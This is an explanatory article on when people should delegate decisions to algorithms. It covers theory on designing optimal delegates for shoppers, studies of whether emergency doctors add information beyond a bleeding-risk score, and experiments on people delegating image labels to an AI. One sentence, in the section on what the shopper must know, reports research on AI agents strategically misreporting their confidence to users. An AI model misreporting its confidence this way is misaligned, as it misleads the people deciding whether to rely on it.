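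A good set therefore leaves the shopper the categories in which the right action hardly varies and gives the algorithm categories that resemble one another down each column. Whether a category belongs in the set depends on which others are in it, so a designer can't judge the categories one at a time. The number of possible sets also grows quickly. Four categories have 16, but a shopper who observes six features has 64 categories and more than 10^19 possible sets.

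### Two features and an unbounded gap

The smallest interesting version has one feature for the shopper and one for the algorithm, and four equally likely states. After shifting and rescaling, the right actions are 0 and 1 in C1, and a and b in C2. The lowest possible team loss is then

(1/8) × min{1, (a − b)², a² + (b − 1)²}.

Each term belongs to one way of dividing the work:

- If the algorithm keeps only C2, it takes actions a and b and makes no errors there. The shopper chooses 1/2 in C1 and loses 1/4. C1 comes up half the time, so the team loss is 1/8.
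- If the algorithm keeps only C1, it makes no errors in C1. The shopper chooses the midpoint of a and b in C2 and loses (a − b)²/4, again half the time.
- If the algorithm keeps both, it takes a/2 and (1 + b)/2 and loses (a² + (b − 1)²)/8 in each category.

Because of the 1 inside the minimum, a good designer can always keep the team loss to 1/8 or less, but the team loss with the oblivious algorithm has no upper limit. When a is 0 and b is 10, the oblivious algorithm takes actions 0 and 5.5 and loses 10.1 in either category. The shopper would lose 25 in C2 and 0.25 in C1 if she decided herself, so she delegates C2 and keeps C1. The team loss is about 5.2, over 40 times the optimal delegate's 0.125. When b is 100, the loss is about 613, and it grows with the square of b.

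This is the proof that the oblivious algorithm can be arbitrarily worse in a team, though a designer could easily repair this particular fault. The shopper delegates only C2, so refitting the algorithm to the purchases she hands over gives actions 0 and 10 and reduces the team loss to 0.125.

### Designing for adoption

A firm that earns a fee on every purchase may care more about how often people use its agent than about how well they do. Suppose the actions are changes from the shopper's usual spending, with a = −10 and b = 11. Deciding alone, the shopper loses 0.25 in C1 and 110.25 in C2.

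| Algorithm's actions | Categories delegated | Team loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (shopper alone) | Neither | 55.25 |
| 0 and 1 | C1 and C2 | 50 |
| −5 and 6 (oblivious) | C2 | 12.6 |
| −10 and 11 (optimal) | C2 | 0.125 |

An algorithm that takes 0 and 1 is perfect in C1 and loses 100 in C2, slightly less than the shopper's 110.25, so she hands over everything. The optimal delegate handles only half of her purchases, but the team loss is 400 times smaller. The firm can adjust the fully adopted design a little, but it has to stay close to 0 and 1 for the shopper to use it in C1, which keeps the team loss above 45. Greenwood and colleagues prove that this gap can also grow without limit. They add that in most two-feature settings, the design that maximises adoption has a higher team loss than the oblivious algorithm working alone.

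The shopper is still better off with the fully adopted agent than with none. In this model she always will be, because she delegates only where the algorithm's expected loss is lower than hers. But she misses out on the much better agent the firm could have built. The firm couldn't see this from usage figures, because the worst of the three agents would handle twice as many purchases as either of the others, and the shopper would be sensible to delegate each one.

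### When a designer can find the best delegate

Greenwood and colleagues call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states. This standard is lenient because just 30 yes-or-no features produce more than a billion states. Even so, they find efficient methods only for special kinds of problems.

In one kind of problem, called separable, the right action is the sum of one part that depends on the shopper's category and another that depends on the algorithm's, and the two categories are statistically independent (there is also a technical condition on the probabilities). Any linear formula with independent features qualifies. Suppose the shopper's part is 0, 1, 2 or 10, and the market adds or subtracts 3, with all combinations equally likely. The shopper can't observe the market, so she loses 9 on average in every category she decides. The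 algorithm observes the market perfectly but can't tell the shopper's categories apart, so its average loss is the variance of her parts among the categories it decides. The team's average loss is 15.7 if the algorithm decides all four categories, 4.6 if it decides only 0 and 1, and (1/4 × 9) + (3/4 × 0.67) = 2.75 if it decides 0, 1 and 2, so the best division leaves only the 10 to the shopper.

If the designer sorts the categories in a separable problem by the shopper's part, the best set is always a run of consecutive categories. With 64 categories, the designer has to check only 2,080 runs.

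The problem is also manageable if either side observes only a few features that the other doesn't. If the shopper has three such features and the algorithm observes everything else, she has eight categories and the designer can try all 256 sets. If the algorithm has only a few such features, the designer can treat a design as a point with one coordinate for each of the algorithm's actions. The designs that the shopper would use in a given category fill an ellipsoid around the right actions for that category. The designer needs to check only the sets of categories whose ellipsoids overlap, which are far fewer than all the possible sets.

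The designer can always easily find out whether a perfect team is possible. The algorithm must handle every category in which the shopper ever errs, so the designer fits the algorithm to those categories and checks whether any errors remain.

In general, though, finding the optimal delegate is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for every case would also solve a large family of problems for which computer scientists believe no efficient method exists. The proof starts from one of these problems, finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. Greenwood and colleagues turn each person into a row of a grid and fill the columns so that acquaintances need similar actions and strangers need opposite ones. An algorithm does well when the rows it keeps agree with one another, so the best rows to keep are those of the largest group of mutual acquaintances.

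NP-hardness is about the worst case, and few companies will face a grid built from a social network. Approximate answers may also be good enough. A real designer's larger difficulty is probably that nobody provides the table of right actions.

### Retraining on the purchases people hand over

A company could instead release a general-purpose agent, observe which purchases people delegate, refit the agent to those purchases, and repeat. If people used a shopping agent mainly for travel, for example, the company would optimise it for travel. For each refit, the designer needs to know only the average right action among the delegated cases in each of the algorithm's categories. Ordinary retraining on past interactions roughly follows this process, even if no one plans it. Greenwood and colleagues show that the team loss never rises from one round to the next and that the process eventually settles.

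Retraining can settle on the wrong design. In the paper's example, the shopper has four categories and the algorithm has two. Retraining ends at actions (0.3, 0.85), but the optimal delegate takes (0.9, 0.1). The grid below is invented, but it produces the same sequence of handovers and the same two final designs. All eight states are equally likely.

| | K1 | K2 | Shopper's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
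| C1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.090 |
| C2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0625 |
| C4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.160 |

The oblivious algorithm uses the column averages, 0.375 and 0.45. Its loss is below the shopper's only in C3, so she delegates only C3, and the team loss is 0.074. The designer refits to C3, which gives (0.2, 0.7). The algorithm's loss is now below the shopper's in C1 too, so she delegates both, and the team loss drops to 0.056. Refitting to both gives (0.3, 0.85) and a team loss of 0.048. She still delegates C1 and C3, so further refitting changes nothing.

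Adoption has doubled and losses have fallen at every step, so to the company this looks like steady success. But an algorithm fitted to C4 alone, with actions 0.9 and 0.1, would reduce the team loss to 0.038. The shopper does worst in C4, and leaving C1 and C3 to her adds less loss.

Retraining can't turn the current agent into the better one. In C4 the right amount to spend is lower in K2 than in K1, but the current agent spends more in K2. In a grid like this, with two equally likely columns, adjusting in the wrong direction always does worse than the shopper's fixed amount. She will therefore never delegate C4 to the agent, and the designer will never receive C4 purchases to learn from. Observing what she buys for herself wouldn't help much, because she always spends 0.5 in C4. The designer would have to find out how those purchases turned out, or what the right amounts would have been,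 in each state of the market. Even a designer who tried the better agent might withdraw it, because the shopper would delegate only a quarter of her purchases to it, down from half.

Simulations by Greenwood and colleagues are more encouraging. A random linear formula determined the right action in each problem, and the person and the algorithm each had between one and six features. The share of 1,000 random problems in which retraining found an optimal delegate ranged from 26%, when the person had six features and the algorithm had one, to 86%, when this was reversed. With six each, it was 52%. When retraining missed the optimum, it was often by a small margin, and as the number of features grew, the team loss after retraining came close to the best possible.

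These results probably overstate how well retraining works. A linear formula is separable, so the market shifts the right action by the same amount in all the shopper's categories. Every candidate design then responds to the market in the same way, and the designs differ only by a constant added to all their actions. The trap in the grid, where C4 needs the opposite response to the market, can't occur. Greenwood and colleagues suggest trying non-linear formulas next, which would be a much harder test.

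### What the shopper has to know

So far the shopper has known whether she or the agent has the lower expected loss in each category. She could plausibly learn this from past handovers or from other users if the agent stayed the same. But retraining changes the agent, so what she has learned goes out of date.

In the grid above, the shopper finds that the original algorithm's loss in C1 is 0.152 and her own is 0.090, so she stops delegating there. After one round of retraining, the algorithm's loss in C1 is 0.065, but she will discover this only if she tries delegating C1 again. If she doesn't, she continues to delegate only C3, and the team loss stays at 0.0625 instead of falling to 0.048. Other users' reports help only if their categories and preferences are like hers.

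She also has to know her own loss. Fügener et al. (2019), in *Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people delegated badly because they misjudged their own abilities. If she relies on the agent's own report of its confidence, the agent may have a reason to mislead her. *The Confidence Game* (2026) analyses such strategic misreporting, with a user who decides whether to delegate after the agent reports high or low confidence.

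Mistakes about whether the shopper or the agent is better at a decision increase the loss more when the agent is specialised. In the four-by-four grid, suppose the shopper wrongly hands over one in ten of her C3 purchases. The team loss rises from 5.3 to about 32 with the optimal delegate, and from 54.5 to about 69 with the oblivious algorithm. The optimal delegate remains better until she hands over more than three sevenths of C3, so in this example a designer should build the general-purpose agent only if users are expected to be that careless.

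People can also want to stay in control, or be biased for or against algorithms, even when they judge accuracy correctly. Greenwood and colleagues propose adjusting the delegation rule for these feelings. A shopper who values control might delegate only if the algorithm's loss is lower than hers by some factor. For a shopper who dislikes surprises, the designer could add a penalty to the algorithm's loss that grows with the gap between its actions and the ones she would have taken.

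A taste for control can make specialised design more valuable. Suppose the shopper in the four-by-four grid delegates only if her own loss is at least five times the algorithm's. In C1, C2 and C4 her loss is only 3.5 to 3.9 times the oblivious algorithm's, so she never uses it and the team loss is 204. Her loss in those categories is at least 19 times the optimal delegate's, so she still uses that one and the team loss is 5.3. In the retraining example, the same taste can prevent retraining from starting. A shopper who wants her loss to be at least 1.5 times the algorithm's won't use the first version even in C3, where the ratio is 1.3, so the designer has no handovers to learn from.

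These calculations are easy for a small grid. Greenwood and colleagues warn that their general results may not hold once the rule includes such preferences. The results do hold if the categories come from habit rather than missing information, for example if a shopper treats all travel purchases alike even though she could tell them apart.

### Evidence from agents that buy things

The simulations contain no real shoppers or agents, but *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tests real agents. It cites the work on optimal delegates as theory and describes its own results as showing what happens when people delegate to agents from leading providers. For each of eight kinds of product, including fitness watches and staplers, the researchers ran 1,000 trials in which an AI agent bought one item from a catalogue. They shuffled the products' positions between trials and calculated each product's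 share of the purchases separately for different AI models.

Market shares like these describe the algorithm's side of the model, meaning what it does with the information it has. They could help a shopper notice that an agent favours certain products, or that a new version chooses differently. They don't measure team loss, because the agent made the purchase in every trial, so nobody decided whether to delegate, and because a market share doesn't show whether the chosen watch suited its wearer. A direct test would need shoppers who choose when to delegate, and a measure of how well each purchase suited them, including those they made themselves.

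## Emergency-room bleeding: what doctors know that a risk score does not

Hospital records show what happened to the patients doctors admitted, and often to those they sent home. This makes emergency rooms a good place to check whether people know things about a case that an algorithm doesn't. In October 2024, Alur and colleagues ran this check on 3,617 patients who came to one of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute gastrointestinal bleeding (sudden bleeding in the digestive tract). An emergency doctor had to decide whether each patient's bleeding was serious enough for admission. The surest way to find the cause is to look inside with a camera, but this is invasive and expensive, especially at short notice.

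### The score and the doctors

US and international guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score for judging the risk. It adds up points for blood urea, haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, fainting and black stools (a sign of digested blood). The patient's sex is a ninth input because it affects how many points a given haemoglobin level adds. The total runs from 0 to 23. The guidelines advise that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. *Comparative performance of pre- and post-endoscopic risk scores for outcome prediction* (October 2026) reports that some doctors also send home patients who score 2.

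Alur and colleagues count an adverse outcome if a patient needed urgent treatment in hospital to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home but was admitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules for admitting everyone above a certain score. Sensitivity is the share of patients with an adverse outcome who are admitted, and specificity is the share of the other patients who are sent home.

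| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Out of 1,000 such patients, about 420 will have an adverse outcome and 580 will be fine. The doctors send home about 4 of the 420 and needlessly admit about 440 of the 580. If they instead admitted everyone with a score above 1 and no one else, they would send home about 8 of the 420 and needlessly admit about 390 of the 580. The doctors therefore avoid one wrong discharge for roughly every dozen extra needless admissions, though the published figures are too rounded to give an exact ratio.

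The most accurate rule is to admit only patients who score above 7, but it sends home 113 of the 420. Accuracy gives equal weight to a needless night in hospital and an untreated haemorrhage, so it is a poor measure of loss here.

### Less accurate but better informed

Doctors can make more errors than an algorithm and still have useful information that the algorithm lacks. Suppose 100 patients have identical values for the score's nine inputs, and 40 of them will have an adverse outcome. The doctors admit 80 patients, including 38 of those 40. They make 44 errors (42 needless admissions and 2 wrong discharges), while a rule that sent everyone home would make only 40. But the risk is 47.5% among the patients they admitted and 10% among those they sent home. No algorithm restricted to the nine inputs could have distinguished the two groups, so the doctors must have information beyond those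 inputs.

Blood thinners are a likely example. They make severe bleeding more likely, but the score leaves them out, and they may not be in the medical record if the patient has rarely seen a doctor. An emergency doctor can ask about them. Unlike the broken leg in Meehl's example, this kind of information changes the odds of an outcome without making it certain.

### Swapping decisions between identical patients

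Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, had already tested for side information with the same 3,617 patients. They put patients with identical inputs into pairs and calculated how the number of errors would change if the two patients in a pair swapped decisions. If the doctors know nothing relevant beyond the inputs, a swap is as likely to remove errors as to add them. In symbols, the hypothesis under test is

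Y ⊥ Ŷ | X.

X stands for the nine inputs, Ŷ for the doctor's decision (1 for admission) and Y for the outcome (1 if adverse). The formula means that for patients with the same X, the decision gives no further information about the outcome. Alur and colleagues made 1,000 artificial datasets by tossing a coin to decide whether to swap each pair. The p-value is roughly the share of these datasets in which the doctors would have made fewer errors than they did, with ties decided at random.

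Most swaps make no difference, because both patients received the same decision or had the same outcome. In 1,000 pairs, only 44 swaps mattered. In 42 of those pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have an adverse outcome and sent the other home. In the other 2 they had done the opposite, and the p-value was below 0.001. With only 100 pairs, 6 swaps mattered, 5 of them in the doctors' favour, and the p-value was 0.061.

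The test doesn't require anyone to decide how much worse a wrong discharge is than a needless admission. When the doctors got both patients in a pair right, swapping the two decisions creates one error of each kind, so it increases the loss however heavily each error counts.

This is strong evidence that the doctors know something the score leaves out, but it doesn't show how much they know, which patients benefit, or that an algorithm couldn't use the same information. The score puts haemoglobin into bands and ignores age, so two patients with identical inputs could be 30 and 85 years old. Alur and colleagues got similar results with alternative definitions of the inputs, but a doctor may still have relied on facts that a hospital could easily give to an algorithm.

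### 669 small groups

To find out where a doctor's opinion helps, Alur and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups with identical inputs. The correlations between admission and outcome within these groups suggested that doctors had extra information, but the groups averaged just over four patients each, and most were too small to prove anything on their own.

Suppose two of four patients will have an adverse outcome, and the doctors admit exactly those two. Someone who picked two of the four at random would also get both right one time in six.

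Testing 669 groups at the usual 5% standard could also produce up to about 33 significant results by chance, even if the doctors knew nothing. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so a group's result counts only if chance would produce it less than once in 13,000 tries. In an exact test, even doctors with a perfect record would need a group of at least 17 patients to reach that standard. The swapping test avoids the problem by pooling all the pairs into one result, but this also prevents it from identifying the patients who benefit.

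Grouping patients by total score gives far fewer and larger groups. Alur and colleagues found that doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes at most scores, including those from 6 to 11 and those just above and below 2. But two patients can have the same score for different reasons, such as low haemoglobin in one and fainting and heart failure in the other. A better algorithm might separate them using the same nine inputs, so this test shows only that doctors can improve on the Glasgow-Blatchford score.

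### Groups that no simple model can split

Alur and colleagues therefore look for groups that are as large as possible but that no feasible algorithm could usefully divide. They start by choosing a class F of models that a hospital might use. A set of patients S is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in F,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α.

The covariance is positive if patients with higher predicted risks tend to do worse. When α is small, no model in F can predict well which patients in S will do badly. A group of patients with identical inputs always satisfies the condition with α = 0, because every model gives them the same prediction. Larger and more varied groups can satisfy it too.

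A multicalibrated partition divides the patients into groups S₁, …, S_K, with every patient in exactly one group and every group α-indistinguishable. A patient's group can reveal a lot about the risk, which might be 5% in one group and 90% in another. But once you know the group, the models in F add almost no information about the risk.

In the bleeding study, F contains every regression tree with a depth of up to three. Each tree predicts a patient's risk from the answers to at most three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse is above 100. The trees could also use the total score, which was included as a tenth input. Alur and colleagues used an existing algorithm that sorts patients into bands of predicted risk, searches for a tree that improves the predictions within a band, and revises the predictions until no tree improves them much. This produced seven groups.

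Within a group of patients, a doctor who outperforms every tree may have information that isn't in the inputs, or may be combining the inputs in a way that takes more than three questions. Alur and colleagues discuss this in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. If the doctor outperformed everything that could be efficiently computed from the inputs, the success would have to come from extra information, but shallow trees cover only a small part of what can be computed. The swapping test helps here because no way of combining the nine inputs can separate patients who have the same values for all of them.

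### How much a doctor's opinion adds

The main theorem gives a minimum for the improvement. In group k, take the straight line γ_k + β_kŶ that best predicts the outcome from the doctor's decision. Then, for every model f in F,

E_k[(Y − γ_k − β_kŶ)²] + 4 Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E_k[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α,

where E_k is the average over the group. The line has a lower squared error than any model in F by at least four times the squared covariance, minus 2α. The proof has three steps.

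1. Without the doctor, the best single prediction for the whole group is its average outcome, and the squared error is the variance of Y. Fitting the line reduces this error by Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)²/Var_k(Ŷ), a standard result for linear regression.
2. Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, so Ŷ² is never larger than Ŷ. If the average of Ŷ is m, its variance is therefore at most m − m², which is never more than 1/4. Dividing by a number no larger than 1/4 is the same as multiplying by at least 4, so the reduction is at least 4 Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)².
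3. For any model f, the squared error is at least Var_k(Y − f(X)), which is at least Var_k(Y) − 2 Cov_k(f(X), Y). The covariance is at most α, so no model in F improves on the group average by more than 2α.

For the 100 imaginary patients, the covariance is 0.38 − (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.06, and α is 0 because their inputs are identical. The theorem guarantees that using the doctors' decisions will reduce the squared error of 0.24 by at least 0.0144. The actual reduction is larger, at 0.0225, because the doctors admit 80% of the patients, so the variance of their decisions is 0.16 instead of the maximum of 0.25.

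This works even if the doctors' decisions are inaccurate. The line corrects for excessive caution. If the decisions are unrelated to the outcome, the line's slope is zero and they don't affect the prediction.

Alur and colleagues also prove a stricter result for models that give yes-or-no predictions of yes-or-no outcomes. If models in F could account for everything that the doctors' decisions reveal about the outcome, the covariance in each group would be at most √(α/2). With α = 0.002 this limit is about 0.032, so a covariance of 0.06 would prove that the models can't replace the doctors' judgement. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be able to verify the condition on α in real data. A hospital can use the theory to choose which groups to examine, but it then has to measure whether doctors add anything in them.

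### A signal without a clear overall gain

Alur and colleagues set aside 724 patients for testing. Among these patients, doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes in some of the seven groups, and doctors seemed to add the most in group 4. Doctors admitted everyone in the highest-risk group, so their decisions there could not correlate with outcomes.

Across all test patients, the mean squared error was 0.1362 when the predictions used the doctors' decisions and 0.1442 when they didn't. The 95% intervals, 0.121 to 0.154 and 0.128 to 0.161, overlap heavily, and Alur and colleagues found no significant improvement. Because both sets of predictions cover the same patients, comparing errors patient by patient would be a more sensitive test than comparing the intervals. Even if the improvement is real, it reduces the error by only about 6%.

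Even when doctors have side information, whether they should decide also depends on how much worse a wrong discharge is than a needless admission. Suppose it is c times as bad. For the 100 imaginary patients, the loss is 42 + 2c if the doctors decide, 60 if everyone is admitted, and 40c if everyone is sent home. Leaving the decision to the doctors is best if c is between about 1.1 and 9. Above 9, the hospital should automatically admit all 100, even though the doctors can tell which of them are at higher risk.

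### Triage policies

For each of the seven groups, a policy can admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the doctor. Alur and colleagues considered all 3⁷ = 2,187 such policies. They highlighted two, shown here with the doctors' own record. The false positive rate is the share of patients without an adverse outcome who are admitted.

| Policy | Decisions automated | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
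|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide for everyone | None | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Automatic admission in the highest-risk group | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Doctors decide only in group 4 | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

Automatically admitting patients in the highest-risk group would have changed no decisions, because the doctors admitted all of them anyway. It might still speed up their care.

Compared with leaving every decision to doctors, the policy that automates 86% of decisions would avoid about 136 needless admissions per 1,000 patients but send home about 10 more people who go on to have an adverse outcome. Its expected loss is lower only if a wrong discharge is less than about 14 times as bad as a needless admission, not counting the doctors' time. Guidelines recommend a sensitivity of at least 99%, and Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be inappropriate for real triage.

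These figures depend on very few patients. If 42% of the test patients had an adverse outcome, the doctors wrongly sent home about one person and the automated policy about eight. The same 724 patients were also used both to identify the attractive policies and to score them, which tends to make those policies look better than they are.

The doctors may also contribute little to the automated policy's results. In the full sample, admitting everyone with a score above 2, without involving a doctor, gives a sensitivity of 97% and a false positive rate of 57%. Keeping doctors in group 4 seems to improve on this by only a few percentage points, and the test set is too small to establish a difference of that size. Most of the reduction in needless admissions seems to come from accepting a lower sensitivity, which the hospital could also do using the old score.

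### Admission can change the outcome

The outcome partly depends on the doctor's decision, but all these tests treat it as something the doctor either foresaw or didn't. Urgent treatment counts only if it happens in hospital, and a return within 30 days counts only if the patient first went home. If specialists sometimes treat bleeding that would have stopped by itself, admission adds to the recorded adverse outcomes, and even doctors who admitted patients at random would seem to have foreseen those outcomes. If hospital care prevents deaths, on the other hand, admission makes doctors seem to have known less than they did.

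Alur and colleagues reply that emergency doctors decide on admission, while a gastrointestinal specialist usually decides on urgent treatment, and that the hospitals also record when discharged patients return. They argue that these two facts substantially reduce the problem of selective labels. Having different doctors make these decisions makes it less likely that a doctor orders treatment to justify an admission. But the specialist can treat only patients in the hospital, so the decision to admit still affects the outcome. Alur and colleagues list this possibility among the limitations of the 2023 test.

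If the doctors had no side information and chose whom to admit by tossing a coin, the swapped pairs would split 42 to 2 only if admission itself multiplied the odds of a recorded adverse outcome by 21. That would mean, for example, a rise in the chance from 2% at home to 30% in hospital, which is hard to believe. But with only 44 informative pairs, the true ratio could be as low as about 5, and a rise from 8% to 30% is more plausible. The doctors probably do have side information, but the pairs may exaggerate how much.

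### What the doctors were trying to do

Alur and colleagues interpret an admission as a prediction that the patient will have an adverse outcome. The doctors may have judged only that there was, say, a 5% chance of one. In that case, their low accuracy reflects caution and is weak evidence of how well they can predict outcomes. They may also admit a frail patient who has nobody at home, which Alur and colleagues would count as an error if nothing went wrong.

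This is a bigger problem for the accuracy comparison than for the test for side information, which only requires decisions and outcomes to be related. If anything, yes-or-no decisions hide some of what doctors know, because a cautious doctor will admit patients with a 10% risk as well as those with a 90% risk. A hospital that wanted to use its doctors' judgement could ask them to estimate the risk before they decide.

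### Stronger algorithms and clinical trials

Newer models use more than the score's nine inputs. PracticeUpdate's *An EHR-Based Machine Learning Model for Risk Stratification* (2024) covers one that uses electronic health records. At 99% sensitivity, the model identified 37.9% of patients as very low risk, compared with 18.5% for the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Using it could spare many patients an admission while still meeting the guidelines' minimum sensitivity.

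*A Clustering-Based Machine Learning Approach for Mortality Prediction in Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (2026) describes a 16-input model that predicts death within 30 days. Its developers tested it on 7,166 patients from another health system. When a patient who died was compared with one who survived, the model gave the patient who died a higher risk 88% of the time, against 77% for the Glasgow-Blatchford score. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because the older score was designed to predict the need for treatment. A hospital that adopted either model would have to test again whether its doctors have useful information that the model lacks, since the new inputs may already include what the doctors used to add.

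Clinical trials in this area have mostly studied advice rather than delegation. *Assessing the Usability of GutGPT* (Chan, You and colleagues, 2023) is a preliminary report on a trial of a chatbot that explains an algorithm's estimates of bleeding risk. The chatbot had mixed effects on doctors' willingness to accept the system. The trial enrolled 106 doctors in training, according to Veeva's registry entry, *artificial intelligent clinical decision support system simulation center study*, but they dealt with simulated cases, so it couldn't measure patients' outcomes.

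The MARS-ED trial tested an algorithm on emergency patients with all sorts of complaints at Maastricht University Medical Center in the Netherlands. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* describes how the algorithm predicts death within 31 days from age, sex and the laboratory results available in the first two hours. The researchers randomly assigned patients to usual care or to care in which doctors also saw the algorithm's score. ReachMD, a medical news site, reports that the score ranked patients well, but that doctors changed the treatment plan for only 1 of the 644 patients in the group with the score. Admissions and lengths of stay were similar in both groups. Doctors saw the score only after making a preliminary plan, which may be one reason they rarely changed it. Because they almost never acted on the score, the trial can't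 show how patients would have done if the hospital had let the algorithm decide.

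## Image classification: whether people hand over the right cases

Image classification is a convenient way to check whether people hand over the right cases, because the correct label for a photograph stays the same no matter who classifies it, whereas admitting a patient can change the outcome that doctors are trying to predict. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) ran a series of online experiments on this in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, which *Information Systems Research* published in 2022. An AI did much better when it could pass some images to people, but people who could pass images to the AI did worse than the AI alone.

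### The experiment

The researchers chose 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each photograph came with ten possible answers, one of them correct. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, a 2016 image classifier that got 77 of the 100 right.

In August 2018, 449 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, classified the images for 5 cents per correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group worked alone. People in the second group could also press a button to delegate an image to the AI. They knew how accurate the AI was but didn't see its answer, and they earned the 5 cents if the AI was right. The third group also classified every image, and the researchers then calculated what would have happened if the AI had passed some images to each person.

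The AI gives each possible answer a score, which works as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. It kept an image if its best score was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise used the person's answer. (This is a simple form of deferral, in which software passes a case to a person instead of deciding it.)

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
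| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who can delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that can pass images to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect handovers | 89.9% |

The small gain from the delegation button could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Anyone in that group could have scored 77% by pressing the button 100 times. When the AI chose what to hand over, only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone.

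The last row counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI got it right. Combined with the other averages, it implies that out of 100 images, both are right on about 59, only the AI on 18, only the person on 13, and neither on 10. Accuracy is highest if the person hands over the 18 and keeps the 13, and it doesn't depend on who handles the other 69.

### Measuring poor delegation

The researchers know the correct answer and the AI's answer for every image. They don't know what a person would have answered on an image she delegated, but they can estimate her chance of getting it right from the people who worked alone, who answered all 100 images. If a share h of them got an image right, delegating it gains an average of 1 − h correct answers when the AI is right and loses an average of h when the AI is wrong. For an image that 30% of people get right, the gain is 0.7 and the loss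 is 0.3.

People can't see in advance whether the AI will get a particular image right, so Fügener and colleagues checked only whether people delegated the images that were harder for people. Among the 59 images that at least 70% of people got right, the fitted delegation rate rises with difficulty, from 2% for images that everyone got right to about 18% for the hardest. Among the other 41 images, it stays at about 18%, whether 60% of people got the image right or only 20%. So people kept more than four fifths of the images that most of them would get wrong.

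### Misjudging one's own ability

People might delegate badly because they can't tell which images they will get wrong, because they don't know a good strategy, or because they don't want to use the AI. A second experiment, with 453 new participants, was designed to distinguish these explanations. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as before, and another was advised to delegate every image they rated below 4. In the last group, the computer applied that rule automatically.

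| Group | Images delegated | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Advice | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Automatic rule | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People delegated more than twice as often when they received advice, so they don't seem to have been very reluctant to use the AI. Even the group with the automatic rule did only about as well as the AI alone. On hard images, delegation was still unrelated to difficulty.

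The certainty ratings suggest why. On easier images, people's certainty rose with their accuracy, but on hard images their average rating stayed at about 2.8 however few of them got the image right. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack metaknowledge, meaning knowledge of what they know and don't know.

To say that people "lack" knowledge of their own ability is a bit strong, because they had some idea of it. When people without advice kept an image, they were right 43% of the time at a certainty rating of 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. They also delegated better than they would have at random, since handing over a random 13% of images would have raised their accuracy from 71.7% to only about 72.4%. But their sense of their own ability was least useful on the hard images, where delegating could have helped most.

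The AI's scores were more useful for deciding which images to hand over, and they remained so when the researchers made the task harder by lowering the image resolution. The AI's accuracy dropped to 54%, and people averaged 48% alone and 51% when they could delegate images to the AI. Letting the AI pass images to people raised accuracy to about 63% at the best cutoff, and almost any cutoff beat both the AI alone and people alone.

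### Too few handovers or the wrong ones

People can delegate too many or too few cases, or they can delegate the right number but choose the wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to measure these two errors separately. The framework is about advice, but the same calculation works for delegation if researchers know both the person's answer and the AI's.

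Researchers often say that people rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Guo and colleagues point out that this definition can lead to contradictory conclusions. If a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, she seems to rely on it too little. But most of her errors may come from accepting the AI's wrong answers, which suggests she relies on it too much.

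They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI:

γ = Pr(she uses the AI's answer | the two answers differ).

They then compare four scores:

- R₀, the baseline, is the better of always using the AI and never using it.
- R, the rational benchmark, is the best expected score for someone who chooses between the two answers using everything she can observe.
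- R_m is the best expected score for someone who must use the AI's answer exactly as often as the real person does, but can choose when.
- B is the real person's score.

The reliance loss is the difference between R and R_m, and the discrimination loss is the difference between R_m and B. The discrimination loss comes from failing to tell which cases suit the AI and which suit the person. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by R − R₀, the most that anyone could gain by combining the person and the AI.

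Suppose a person and an AI classify 100 images. They agree on 60 and are right on all of them. They disagree on 40, and exactly one of them is right each time:

| Images where they disagree | Number | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Household objects | 20 | 6 | 14 |

Always using the AI gives 60 + 22 = 82 correct answers, and never using it gives 78, so R₀ is 82. The best policy is to use the AI for animals only, which gives R = 60 + 16 + 14 = 90. Suppose the person uses the AI in 10 of the disagreements, 5 animals and 5 objects picked at random. On average, she gets 7 animals and 12 objects right, so B is 60 + 7 + 12 = 79. If she had used the AI on 10 animals instead, she would have got 10 animals and 14 objects right on average, so R_m is 60 + 10 + 14 = 84.

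She therefore falls 11 short of the benchmark. She loses 6 by using the AI too rarely and 5 by using it on the wrong images. Dividing these losses by R − R₀ = 8 gives 0.75 and 0.625.

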